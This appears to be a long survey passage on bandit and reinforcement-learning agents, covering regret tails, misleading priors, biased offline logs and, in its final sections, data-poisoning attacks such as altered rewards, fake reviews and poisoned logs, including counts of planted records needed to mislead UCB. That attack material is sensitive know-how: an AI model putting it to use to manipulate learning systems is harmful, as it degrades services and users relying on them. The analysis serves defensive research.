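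An agent can also use knowledge of when the run will end. In *Robustness of Anytime Bandit Policies*, Salomon and Audibert (2011) studied agents that don't know the run length T, on problems with rewards between 0 and 1. They looked at the chance that regret exceeds a fixed multiple of ln T, which is far smaller than a loss proportional to T. For the UCB rule of Auer and colleagues, this chance falls about as fast as 1/(ln T)³. More exploration raises the power of ln T, but they proved that no algorithm that doesn't know T can do better than some power of ln T on all such problems. This fits the 1/x tail, because if x is a power of ln T, so is 1/x.

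In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. If the probability is 1/4, a good algorithm must soon settle on the safe action, so by a step somewhat larger than ln T it has tried the risky action only about ln ln T times. If the probability is 3/4, the risky action can still fail that many times in a row, with a probability of about one over a power of ln T. The agent then learns nothing about the risky action while it uses the safe one, so by the time it discovers the mistake, it has already lost more than the permitted multiple of ln T.

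An agent that knows T can replace ln t with ln T in its bonus and do this exploration at the start. Salomon and Audibert show that the chance of regret exceeding a suitable multiple of ln T then falls as a power of T. In the two-action example with 200 misleading observations and T = 1,000,000, such an agent returns to the better action after using the worse one about 5,400 times, compared with about 36,000 for the ordinary UCB agent. But the rule is designed for a run of length T and may do badly if the run ends earlier or later. Instead of T, an agent can use the best action's average reward to tell when its current choice falls short, even if it doesn't know which action is best.

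Under all these rules, the probability of regret proportional to T still falls only as a power of T. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) proved in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* that no consistent algorithm can make this probability fall exponentially in some power of T. Every algorithm with logarithmic regret on each fixed problem is consistent, so a designer who wants such a light tail must give up logarithmic regret.

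Simchi-Levi and colleagues keep a different guarantee, which limits expected regret on the worst problem for a given T to about √T. Their bonus is

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\eta\, T \ln T}}{n}$$

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and η is a tuning constant. This bonus is much wider than the usual one when n is small, so the agent tests all actions thoroughly at first. It then shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, which lets the agent commit later in the run.

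The agent can abandon the best action after n tries only if the noise both overcomes the wide bonus, with a chance of about e^(−T/n), and hides the action's true lead D, with a chance of about e^(−nD²). (Both expressions omit constants in the exponent.) The first chance is tiny when n is small, and the second when n is large. Even at the worst n, the bound on the combined chance is about e^(−D√T). Simchi-Levi and colleagues also prove that, for losses proportional to T, no algorithm with the same worst-case guarantee can improve on the √T in the exponent. Underestimating σ doesn't change the form of these results, but it can ruin an ordinary UCB agent.

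The table below compares three of the rules on the two-action example over a million steps, with η = 4 for the last rule. In the final column, the agent starts with 300 misleading observations of the better action, and the figures include the rival's bonus.

| Rule | Chance of a loss in proportion to T | Expected regret from an ordinary start | Loss before first return after a misleading start |
|---|---|---|---|
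| Ordinary UCB | about 1/T | 276 | 100,000 (no return) |
| UCB with doubled exploration (b = 1) | about 1/T² | 553 | 1,250 |
| UCB with the wider early bonus | exponentially small in √T | 6,900 | 30 |

Doubling the exploration adds about 277 to regret per run, but prevents nearly 99,000 before the first return if the agent starts with this misleading record. It therefore reduces average regret if more than about one run in 360 starts that way. The wider early bonus adds about another 6,300 per run and prevents only about 1,200 more, so it isn't worthwhile against this record. It would be worthwhile against much larger ones, because it takes about 24,000 such observations to keep an agent with this bonus from returning for the whole run.

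A designer can also choose a compromise between logarithmic regret and √T. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, let expected regret on a fixed problem grow like T^β, with β between 0 and the exponent allowed for the worst problem. If the agent knows T, the lowest achievable chance of a large loss is about exp(−T^β), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If it doesn't know T, the chance of losing more than x is about exp(−x^β). Knowing T therefore helps most against losses of moderate size, as in Salomon and Audibert's result, and makes little difference to the chance of a loss proportional to T.

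### What to report besides the mean

Risk assessors first need to choose which loss to measure, because the reward collected in one run depends on noise as well as the agent's choices. If the noise has a variance of 1 per step, its total over a million steps has a standard deviation of 1,000, which would hide a typical regret of 276. In a simulation, assessors can remove this noise by counting how often the agent takes each wrong action and multiplying each count by that action's true loss per use.

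Quantiles show how these losses are spread, but the right quantile depends on how many agents will run. If about one run in 10,000 is a disaster, the 99th percentile looks normal. That percentile may be enough for someone who runs ten agents, but someone who runs 100,000 should expect about ten disasters. The losses can also be hard to express in money. Panda and Agrawal give the example of clinical trials, where a run with high regret could expose many patients to an inferior treatment.

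The worst run in a test is informative only if the number of runs is known. With a 1/x tail, the largest loss among M runs grows roughly in proportion to M until it reaches the most that an agent can lose. The worst of 100 test runs may therefore understate the worst of 10,000 deployed agents by a factor of 100. An average over the worst 1% of runs has a similar weakness, because it depends heavily on a few extreme runs that a small test will probably miss. Reporting the fraction of runs in which the agent still prefers a wrong action at the end would help separate agents that recovered slowly from those that never did.

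Regret given a bad start is much easier to measure than the tail itself. The assessor gives the agent a specified misleading record, as Cowan and colleagues did with their sixty transitions, and reports the distribution of losses that follows. If the record could arise by chance, multiplying its probability by the average loss gives its contribution to mean regret. The 34 bad observations described earlier add about 100,000 to a UCB agent's regret over a million steps, but they contribute less than 0.01 to its expected regret, so the mean alone would not reveal them.

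Fan and Glynn's change of measure also suggests a way to estimate the tail without millions of ordinary runs, using importance sampling. The assessor simulates a problem in which the best action is worse than it really is, so that the agent abandons it in most runs. The assessor then weights each run by how likely its observations are in the true problem relative to the simulated one, which gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent would abandon the action in the true problem.

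These probabilities don't apply when the misleading data comes from a faulty log or a deliberate attack. In those cases, the assessor can instead plot the loss against the number of misleading observations.

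## Starting from a wrong prior or from biased records

A wrong prior or a biased log can mislead an agent before its first action, without any bad luck. If the agent describes its beliefs about transitions with a Dirichlet distribution, as MDP-PS does, the two have the same effect, because the distribution's parameters act like counts. The agent's estimate of the probability of reaching state y is

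$$\hat p_y = \frac{w\,m_y + N_y}{w + N}$$

where m_y is the probability the prior gave to y, N_y is the number of observed transitions to y, and N is the total number of observations. The prior's weight w is the sum of its parameters.

For example, a prior with parameters 32, 4 and 4 produces the same beliefs as a uniform prior (1, 1 and 1) followed by a log of 37 transitions, split 31, 3 and 3, so a posterior-sampling agent makes the same draws in both cases. The difference matters only to the people in charge of the agent. An engineer who discovers that the log came from another machine can subtract its 37 entries, but there are no entries to check when the prior came from an expert's confidence.

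### The same evidence under different prior weights

In the earlier machine with the added state Slow, the agent values Down, Slow and Up at 0, 1 and 2. In Down, it can choose a patch or an overhaul. It knows that a patch always leads to Slow, so a patch is worth 1. An overhaul leads to Down, Slow and Up with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so it is worth 1.4. Neither repair brings an immediate reward, so each patch loses 0.4 compared with an overhaul.

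The agent has already done ten overhauls, which led to the three states 2, 2 and 6 times, so its evidence is accurate. But its prior puts the probabilities of reaching those states after an overhaul at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which would make an overhaul worth only 0.3.

A random draw favours the overhaul when the drawn probability of Up exceeds that of Down. If the updated parameters for Up and Down are u and d, the chance of this equals the chance of at most u − 1 heads in u + d − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With a prior weight of 10, u is 7 and d is 10, so the chance is 23%. The table gives exact results for other weights, with the state values held fixed:

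| Prior | Estimated value of the overhaul | Chance of an overhaul on the next visit | Average loss before the next overhaul | Further overhauls needed to rank it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, weight 3 | 1.31 | 91% | 0.04 | none |
| Wrong, weight 10 | 0.85 | 23% | 1.4 | 8 |
| Wrong, weight 20 | 0.67 | 2.2% | 18 | 25 |
| Wrong, weight 40 | 0.52 | 1 in 12,000 | 4,700 | 60 |
| Wrong, weight 80 | 0.42 | 1 in 1.9 billion | 740 million | 130 |

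As in the two-action example, the number of new observations needed grows in proportion to the weight of the misleading data, but the wait for the next observation grows exponentially.

A UCB rule is also vulnerable if it counts the prior's weight as observations. Under the KL condition that MDP-UCB uses, the agent would return to the overhaul around step 1,000 if the prior's weight were 40, and around step 94 million if it were 80. If the agent calculated its confidence range from only the ten real overhauls, it would return immediately in both cases. A designer can therefore use a prior to set the starting estimate without letting it reduce the agent's uncertainty.

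### Regret and the prior probability of the truth

The standard guarantees for posterior sampling (often called Thompson sampling), like the PSRL bounds mentioned earlier, average over environments drawn from the agent's own prior. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that this average regret over n steps with K actions is at most 14√(nK) for any prior. An environment with very low prior probability adds almost nothing to the average, however badly the agent does there.

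Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, instead studied regret in one fixed environment. Their agent has two actions and two candidate models, and assigns the true model prior probability p. They proved that regret is at most of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. The upper bounds assume that no single reward can favour one model over the other by more than a fixed factor. The matching lower bounds don't need this assumption.

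In the hard case for a poor prior, a safe action succeeds half the time under both models. The other action succeeds with probability ½ + Δ under the true model and ½ − Δ under the false one. The agent takes this better action only when it draws the true model, which at first happens on a fraction p of steps. It needs to try the action about 1/Δ² times to change the odds between the models substantially, which takes about 1/(pΔ²) steps. It loses about Δ per step during this period, so its total loss is about 1/(pΔ). The loss can't exceed ΔT, the loss from using the safe action on all T steps. The two expressions are equal when Δ is about 1/√(pT), and the regret is then about √(T/p).

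A confident Dirichlet prior can make p very small. In the machine example, before the ten overhauls, a prior weight of 10 gives a 1 in 256 chance that the overhaul is better than the patch, and a weight of 40 gives a 1 in 4.8 million chance. If we use these chances as p, √(1/p) rises from 16 to about 2,200. This is a rough guide because Liu and Li's theorem covers only two candidate models, but it agrees with the exponential waits in the table.

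Their proof also helps compare a wrong prior with bad luck. They show that the expected value of 1/p, where p is now the agent's current probability for the truth, stays constant as data arrive. With two models, the expected odds against the truth therefore stay constant too. In the hard case, the agent still becomes nearly certain of the truth eventually. The average doesn't fall because a few runs have enormous odds against the truth.

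Bad luck therefore has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever moving an agent from even odds to odds of 99 to 1 against the truth. An agent whose prior gives the truth a probability of 1% starts at those odds.

Liu and Li conclude that posterior sampling may explore too little in general. They leave open whether a modified version could be less sensitive to a bad prior and still benefit from a good one.

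### Priors meant to express ignorance

A prior can cause problems even if it wasn't meant to favour any action. In *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, Honda and Takemura (2013) studied normally distributed rewards when the agent knows neither the means nor the variances. They used priors with a density proportional to (σ²)^(−1−α), where σ² is the variance and a larger α favours smaller variances. This family includes the Jeffreys and reference priors, two standard choices for expressing ignorance.

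They proved that posterior sampling attains the lower bound on regret if α is negative and one action is uniquely best. It misses the bound in some problems with the reference prior, and its expected regret grows as a power of T with the Jeffreys prior. Both negative results hold even if there are only two actions and the agent knows everything about the worse one.

The agent may rarely retry the better action if its first few rewards from that action are low and close together, because it then infers that the action's rewards hardly vary. Suppose the true variance is 1 and the first two rewards are 0.01 apart and about 1 below the other action's mean. Under the Jeffreys prior, the agent retries the better action on only one step in 160,000. About one pair of rewards in 180 is that close together, though such pairs are not always low.

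A rough calculation links this to the regret tails discussed earlier. After n forced tries, the probability that the agent waits more than x steps to retry the action falls roughly as x to the power −(n − 1)/(n − 1 + 2α). If the exponent is above −1, the expected loss grows as a power of T. The table uses Honda and Takemura's number of forced tries for each prior:

| Prior | α | Forced tries of each action | Exponent for the first wait | Expected regret |
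|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the variance | −1 | 5 | −2 | attains the lower bound |
| Uniform in the standard deviation | −½ | 4 | −1.5 | attains the lower bound |
| Reference | 0 | 3 | −1 | misses the bound in some problems |
| Jeffreys | ½ | 2 | −0.5 | grows as a power of T |

Honda and Takemura point out that the high expected regret under the last two priors comes from very large losses in a few runs, and that the agent does well in the other runs. They don't call these priors bad.

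### Small errors over short runs

Over a long enough run, an agent can often recover as long as its prior doesn't rule out the truth. That is little help to a news site that has only ten chances to recommend an article before a visitor leaves. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied such short runs. They assume that nature draws each environment from a true prior while the agent uses a slightly different one. The expected reward lost because of the difference is then at most

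$$2H^2\,\varepsilon\,B$$

where H is the number of steps and B is the largest possible difference between the mean rewards of two actions. The total-variation distance ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event.

On an average step, the agent with the wrong prior chooses differently from the agent with the correct prior with probability at most 2ε. The chance that their choices differ at least once in H steps is therefore at most 2Hε, and after that the agent with the wrong prior can lose up to B on every step, so the bound on its loss grows with H². This factor is unavoidable in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors that make the agent lose about H²ε/2 when there are many more actions than steps and ε is far below 1/H.

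For H = 10 steps, ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 2, compared with a maximum possible loss of 10. The bound becomes uninformative once ε reaches 1/(2H), so over 10,000 steps it is useful only if the two priors differ by less than 0.00005. It is also an average over environments drawn from the true prior, so it gives no guarantee for any particular environment.

In one experiment, agents faced a series of ten-step problems with six actions. The rewards of some actions were strongly correlated, so trying one also gave information about others. One agent learned only the prior's means from earlier problems, and its reward levelled off well below that of an agent with the correct prior. Another agent also learned the correlations, and after exploring for 5,000 problems it did almost as well as the agent with the correct prior. An agent can therefore lose reward if its prior wrongly treats actions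 as unrelated, even if the prior's mean for each action is right.

### Priors over complete MDPs

Gopalan and Mannor (2014), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, extended the analysis to MDPs. Their agent knows the rewards. Each time it returns to its starting state, it draws a complete model and follows that model's best policy until the next return. They proved that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent takes a suboptimal action grows only logarithmically.

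The theorem requires the prior to put enough probability near the true model. The agent must also be certain to return to its starting state under every policy it might choose. For each transition, the probability under every model the prior allows must be within a fixed factor of the true probability. As stated, this last condition excludes a Dirichlet prior over all transition vectors, because such a prior allows probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. The result therefore doesn't cover the agent in the machine example.

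It fits problems such as Gopalan and Mannor's queue, where the only unknown is the rate at which packets arrive. The agent chooses fast or slow service, but it learns about the arrival rate either way. A wrong prior there can delay learning, but it can't lead the agent to an uninformative action the way it does with the patch.

### The case for posterior sampling, and what it assumes

Osband and Van Roy (2017) give the strongest general argument for posterior sampling in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* They consider MDPs with fixed-length episodes and compare PSRL, which draws one complete model per episode, with optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2.

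They object mainly that existing optimistic algorithms are optimistic about too many things at once. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of 50 states, half of which pay a reward of 1. After n tries, the agent can estimate the action's average reward to within about 1/√n. UCRL2 sets a separate upper limit for each state, which it has visited only about n/50 times, and assumes that every state is at its limit at once. This makes the range about seven (√50) times too wide, so the agent keeps exploring long after it has enough data. PSRL's draws are too high for some states and too low for others, so the errors largely cancel.

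Osband and Van Roy also prove that PSRL's expected regret is at most about twice the bound for any optimistic algorithm with the standard kind of proof. Given the data so far, the true model and the drawn model have the same probability distribution, so the drawn model's best value equals the true one on average. This gives PSRL the optimism it needs without a deliberate bonus. But the argument holds only if the environment was really drawn from the agent's prior. In the machine example with a weight of 40, the agent's draws for the overhaul are heavily pessimistic, averaging 0.52 when its true value is 1.4.

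Osband and Van Roy's experiments show that PSRL can tolerate some errors in its prior. In chains of up to 100 states, only a policy of moving right at every step earned a reward. Such chains are very atypical of the agent's uniform prior, yet PSRL learned the best policy in all ten runs at every length, far faster than UCRL2. On a chain of ten states, they also varied the weights of the priors over several orders of magnitude. Only priors that made the agent learn about rewards too quickly caused problems, and only in some runs.

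However, all of these transition priors treated every next state alike. None of them confidently supported a wrong action, unlike the rigged counts, which sharply raised the regret of MDP-PS. The two sets of results are compatible because a vague prior leaves untried actions a good chance of looking attractive in a draw.

### When optimistic fake data run out

A designer might try to prevent pessimism by adding favourable observations. BOLT, an algorithm from 2012, scores each action as if it had already led to the best next state a fixed number of extra times. Osband and Van Roy found that in highly random environments BOLT can settle too fast and incur linear regret.

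In the machine example, suppose the agent adds five imaginary transitions to Up whenever it evaluates an overhaul, and otherwise starts with a uniform prior. It stops overhauling if real transitions to Down ever outnumber those to Up by six, which happens to one agent in 729. Because the patch has a known value and the number of imaginary transitions never grows, these agents never overhaul again. They lose 0.4 on every later visit to Down, so the whole group's expected regret grows in proportion to time.

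More agents abandon the better action when the actions are close in value. If an overhaul led to Up on 42% of tries and to Down on 38%, then 55% of agents would eventually abandon it, though each would lose only 0.04 per visit.

As the number of real tries N increases, the effect of a fixed number of fake observations shrinks roughly as 1/N, while the random error in the estimate shrinks only as 1/√N. The added optimism can therefore disappear while the estimate is still unreliable. A UCB bonus shrinks at the same rate as the random error and grows again while the agent isn't trying the action.

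### When old records help

Many agents start with a log from an earlier policy, another site or a previous model of machine. A log that accurately describes the new environment reduces the exploration needed. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, proved that without a limit on the log's bias, no algorithm can both gain this benefit when the log is accurate and do as well as an ordinary UCB agent when it isn't.

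Their proof compares two bandit problems with identical logs, in which action 2 looks slightly worse than action 1. The log is accurate in the first problem, but in the second, action 2 is now slightly better. To gain substantially from the log in the first problem, the agent has to skip most of the tries of action 2 that a UCB agent would make. Those tries are the only way to tell the two problems apart, so in the second problem the agent keeps choosing action 1 and its regret grows faster than √T. This holds even with an infinitely long log, because old data can't show whether the environment has changed.

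Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, therefore requires the designer to supply a number V for each action, an upper limit on the difference between its old and new average rewards. The agent calculates one upper confidence bound from new data alone. It calculates a second by pooling old and new data and adding

$$\frac{n}{N + n}\,V$$

to the usual bonus, where n is the number of old observations and N is the number of new ones. It then scores the action by the lower of the two. If V is correct, both are valid upper limits, so the lower one is too. If V is very large, the agent ignores the log.

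In the two-action example with 200 misleading observations, the simplified UCB rule returns to the better action at step 8,100. An allowance of V = 0.1 is only a quarter of the true bias, but it reduces the apparent deficit from 0.3 to 0.2 and moves the return to step 55, which has already passed. An allowance this small isn't enough when the log is long. With 1,000 old observations and V = 0.1, the agent would return at about step 485 million. Any V of at least 0.3 removes the deficit, however long the log.

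The benefit of a log comes from its records of inferior actions, since these let the agent reject them sooner. For an action that is worse than the best by Δ, Cheung and Lyu show that the log reduces the regret bound by an amount proportional to

$$n\,\Delta\,\max\Big(1 - \frac{V + b}{\Delta},\,0\Big)^2$$

where b is the old average minus the new one. Suppose that Δ is 0.1 and V is 0.05. An unbiased log gives a quarter of the largest possible saving. If the log overstates the inferior action by 0.05, the saving is zero, but if it understates it by 0.05, the agent gets the full saving. A biased record can therefore be more useful than an accurate one when the error happens to point the right way.

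Cheung and Lyu tested MIN-UCB on bandits with four actions. With a small V, it had lower regret than ordinary UCB and gained more from longer logs. With a large V, it performed like ordinary UCB, while rules that always used the log were unreliable. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) studies a related goal, finding the best action rather than earning reward along the way, and also tests the two directions of bias separately. Its beneficial logs overstate the value of the best of five actions and understate the values of the others.

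### Where a limit on the bias can come from

The impossibility result rules out obtaining a useful V from the agent's early rewards alone. The designer needs other evidence, such as how much results differed between earlier sites or how the log was produced.

Huang and Wu (2023), in *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data*, take the second approach. They use the causes of two kinds of bias, confounding and selection bias, to calculate a range that must contain each action's true mean. Confounding occurs when something affects both the choice of action and its result, and selection bias occurs when the log includes only some of the cases.

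For example, suppose half the machines are badly worn. Overhauls work on 90% of lightly worn machines and 50% of badly worn ones, while quick fixes work on 60% and 10%. Overhauls are better for both kinds. But if technicians overhaul only badly worn machines and use quick fixes on the rest, the logged success rates are 50% for overhauls and 60% for quick fixes. More data of this kind would only make a naive agent more confident in the wrong repair.

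If the agent knows how the technicians chose, it can calculate limits on each repair's success rate. The log covers overhauls for only half of the machines, and the success rate for the other half could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate must lie between 25% and 75%. The same calculation gives 30% to 80% for quick fixes. The true rates, 70% and 35%, lie within these ranges. The agent no longer starts with a false ranking, but it still has to try both repairs because the ranges overlap.

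A single limit on the log's error can be too crude when actions share features. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that predict rewards from a weighted sum of features. A log from a hot factory might be accurate about the effect of a machine's age but wrong about the effect of temperature. If the designer limits only the total error in the weights to ρ, the worst-case regret is still at least of order min(ρT, √(dT)), where d is the number of features and T is the number of steps, even if the agent knows the old weights exactly. With ten features and 10,000 steps, a limit above about 0.03 doesn't improve the order of the worst-case bound.

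Han and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each direction in the space of features. Like MIN-UCB, their algorithm uses the lower of two upper bounds, one computed from new data alone and one that also uses the log. In simulations, it gained most when the log contained many observations in directions with little bias, and otherwise performed about as well as an agent without a log.

They also give a version that estimates the limits in stages, using both old and new data. But they note that the agent's own feedback can't identify these limits without further assumptions, which agrees with Cheung and Lyu's result. If the limits are too small, the guarantee no longer covers the part of the algorithm that uses the log.

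These results concern bandits, and Cheung and Lyu leave MDPs to future work. Extending them to MDPs is not simple, because a biased transition record also distorts the state values that the agent uses to judge other actions. If the state values are fixed, a limit on the error in the transition probabilities gives a limit on the error in an action's value. For the overhaul, the transition probabilities under the wrong prior differ from the true ones by a total of 1.2. With state values that range from 0 to 2, the error in the overhaul's value is at most 1.2 × 2/2 = 1.2, and the actual error is 1.1. When the agent estimates the state values from the same log, errors in those estimates add to this error.

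### Reducing the weight of old data

A designer who can't put an upper limit on the bias in old data can give that data less weight. A power prior does this by raising the probability of the old data under each model to a power a between 0 and 1. For transition counts, this means multiplying every old count by a.

Suppose the machine's agent starts with a log of 100 overhauls, of which 80 led to Down, 10 to Slow and 10 to Up, and no other prior information. With a = 0.8, the log has a weight of 80, and after the ten accurate new overhauls the chance of another overhaul is 1 in 1.9 billion per visit. With a = 0.1, the chance is 23%. Because the wait for another overhaul grows exponentially with the log's weight, a moderate discount can shorten it greatly. But the agent also discards the same share of the information when the log is accurate.

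The ten new overhauls are already evidence that the log is wrong. If the true chance of reaching Up were 10%, six or more such transitions in ten tries would occur only about once in 6,800 sets. Statisticians call such a mismatch prior-data conflict. Ordinary updating with a Dirichlet distribution moves the estimate towards the new data, but it doesn't reduce certainty because of the conflict. The total weight rises by ten whether the new results match the old ones or contradict them.

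Interval models use a set of priors instead of one. Suppose the designer keeps the wrong prior's probabilities but allows its weight to be anything from 5 to 40. If the ten new overhauls had matched the prior, every weight would have given the overhaul the same estimated value, 0.3. With the actual results, the estimates range from 0.52 to 1.03. This range includes the patch's value of 1, so it is still unclear which option is better. An agent that acts on the upper end of the range would choose the overhaul again and collect the missing data. After about 70 overhauls with outcomes in typical proportions, even the lowest estimate exceeds 1.

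Before the agent has any new data, however, this interval has no width, because all the priors in the set have the same average. An agent that starts by following the log would never overhaul, so it would never discover the conflict. Methods that set the discount a by checking how well old and new data agree have the same weakness, because they need some new observations of every action, including those that look bad in the log. In this example, ten compulsory overhauls at the start would be enough to reveal the problem. If the log were right, the agent would lose 0.7 on each overhaul, or 7 in total.

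## Early data planted by an attacker

Untampered early data misleads an agent only if its errors happen to favor the wrong action, but an attacker can plant records that do. By changing the agent's first records, the attacker can also influence which data it collects later. An agent that avoids an action gathers no data about it to correct the error, so the attacker doesn't need to keep tampering.

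Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give click fraud as an example of planted data. A bot can repeatedly trigger an advertisement without clicking on it, which makes the advertisement look unpopular and helps a competitor. They expect a saboteur to plant faulty data at the beginning, when a small amount can reverse the ranking of two actions. Some earlier guarantees hold only if false data never shrink an action's lead by more than a constant factor. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, point out that this condition rules out almost any corruption early in learning.

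### What the attacker can reach

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study an attacker who sees each action and its reward, and can change the reward before the agent receives it. This could happen in a large system where one component selects actions, another collects rewards and a third updates the policy. However, the attacker needs access throughout the run.

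An attacker may instead change stored data. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, describe a news site that records clicks during the day and updates its agent at night. Someone who gets into the store before the update can change the recorded rewards, but not the record of which articles the site showed. In their simulations with five actions and 1,000 stored steps, such changes always made the agent choose the worst action next with a probability of at least 95%. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the changes were under 10% of the size of the rewards for an epsilon-greedy agent, under 5% for posterior sampling and under 2% for UCB.

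Many attackers can't alter genuine feedback. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker can only add records, such as restaurant reviews from fake accounts. Each record must be valid, for example a rating from one to five stars, but it can concern any action, including one the agent has never tried. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) also requires all the fake records to be in the log that the agent starts with, so everything the agent observes afterwards is genuine.

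In an MDP, the attacker can also falsify transitions. Rakhsha and Radanovic (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, study attackers who change the rewards or the transition probabilities during training. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), an attacker can also change the context that a bandit agent observes before it chooses, or replace the action it chose with another.

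| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Altered rewards | The reward of the action just taken | The feedback channel, throughout the run |
| Altered transitions | Where an action leads, or appears to lead | The environment or its sensors during training |
| Injected records | Nothing genuine; adds valid records | Ability to submit feedback, such as fake accounts |
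| Poisoned historical data | Stored rewards, or extra records in a log | The data store, once, before the agent uses it |

The test with sixty rigged transitions is closest to the last row, because the experimenters set the counts only once.

### How many records are enough

In the two-action example, the simplified UCB rule returns to a neglected action once the step count exceeds e^(ng²/2), where n is the number of misleading observations and g is the action's apparent deficit. Setting this equal to the length of the run gives the number of planted observations that keep the agent away for all T steps:

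$$n = \frac{2\ln T}{g^2}$$

These figures are calculated from the example and don't come from a published attack. With g = 0.3 and a million steps, the attacker must plant about 307 observations (n). The agent then loses 0.1 per step, or about 100,000 in total, which is more than 300 per planted observation. A run of a billion steps would take only about 460 planted observations, because each tenfold increase in length adds about 51. Agents that run for longer are more attractive targets because the possible damage grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, while the number of observations the attacker must plant grows with ln T.

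An attacker needs fewer planted observations if they show lower rewards. With g = 1, 28 are enough. If the agent accepts any number as a reward, a single observation about 5.3 below the other action's mean would be enough. Limits on valid rewards therefore force an attacker to plant more observations, but they don't stop the attack.

Extra exploration also raises the number of observations needed. Studies of attacks on UCB by Jun, Liu and Zeng and their co-authors use a wider bonus of 3σ√(ln t / n), where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The same calculation then gives 9 ln T / g², or about 1,400 observations. Zeng, He and colleagues prove more generally that if one action's average is far enough below that of the attacker's preferred action, UCB avoids the lower-average action, with high probability, for a time that grows exponentially with the number of records.

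An epsilon-greedy agent with epsilon fixed at 0.1 is much harder to mislead for long. It recovers from n planted observations in about 60n steps, so an attacker would have to plant about 17,000 to mislead it throughout a run of a million steps. However, its regret grows in proportion to the run length T even without an attack.

The calculation also works for the machine with two repairs. Suppose an attacker fills the starting log with failed overhauls and the agent estimates the quick fix correctly at 0.3. Under the retry condition for MDP-DMED, about 50 failures keep the agent from overhauling for a million steps, and it loses 0.2 per step. The earlier log, in which 10 of 100 overhauls worked, was twice as long but kept the agent from overhauling only until step 40,000.

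### Attacks that continue during the run

Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker who alters rewards can make a UCB or epsilon-greedy agent choose a worse action on all but a small share of steps. The total change to the rewards grows only about as fast as ln T, where T is the number of steps (for epsilon-greedy, if epsilon shrinks like 1/t). The attacker doesn't need to know the actions' mean rewards in advance. For UCB in the two-action example, one choice of parameters in their theorem gives a 95% probability that the total change is at most about 380 over a million steps. The agent then uses the better action at most 126 times and loses about 100,000 in reward.

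An attacker needs to alter only about ln T rewards. Lowering the better action's rewards makes the problem look like an ordinary one with a different best action, so the agent tries the apparently inferior action only about that many times, as in Fan and Glynn's proof about regret tails.

Raising the inferior action's rewards would require the attacker to change far more rewards. The agent would then use that action on nearly every step, and Jun and colleagues note that the attacker would have to alter the reward each time.

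Liu and Shroff extended the result to every bandit algorithm that has logarithmic regret with high probability. Their attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm or the mean rewards, and the total change to the rewards still grows no faster than ln T. They describe this as the first proof that no algorithm is robust to an attacker who sees each action before altering its reward. The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that keep trying every action at a constant rate, but those don't achieve logarithmic regret.

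The evidence conflicts on which algorithm is easiest to attack. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proved the first lower bound on how much an attacker must alter rewards to manipulate UCB, and gave an attack that matches it up to factors of ln ln T. It suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomised rules such as epsilon-greedy. In Liu and Shroff's simulations, however, attacking UCB required a larger total change to the rewards than attacking epsilon-greedy or posterior sampling.

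The difference probably comes from the attacks. Liu and Shroff used the same attack on every algorithm, and UCB required a larger total change to the rewards because it kept exploring longer. An attack designed for UCB can take advantage of how UCB waits longer to retry an action with a worse record. Jun and colleagues show that an attacker who knows T can reduce the total change to the order of √(ln T) per action. An epsilon-greedy agent keeps making random tries however bad an action looks, so the attacker can't reduce the total this way.

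### Fake reviews and poisoned logs

Adding fake records is nearly as effective as altering real ones if valid rewards can fall far enough below the mean of the action the attacker wants to promote. Under this condition, Zeng, He and colleagues prove that on the order of ln T fake records per competing action make UCB choose the promoted action on all but about ln T steps. Related results cover posterior sampling and epsilon-greedy. The UCB guarantee also holds if the attacker must spread the records over time in small batches.

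They tested the attack on ten films, with success-or-failure rewards based on real ratings, over runs of up to a million steps. When the fake records came early, UCB chose the least popular film 99.68% of the time. When the same records arrived at random times, it chose that film 0.02% of the time. By a random point in a long run, the agent usually has so much real data on the best films that a limited number of fake ratings barely changes their averages. Each setting had only 20 runs, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

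A log poisoned before deployment raises a further difficulty for the attacker. Zeng, Poon and colleagues count the planted records needed to make UCB choose the promoted action on every later step, assuming that the log contains few genuine records. For K actions, the number is of order K ln T if the promoted action's mean is well above the lowest possible reward. If its mean is almost at that minimum, the number rises to the order of

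$$T^{2/3}\,(K\ln T)^{1/3}$$

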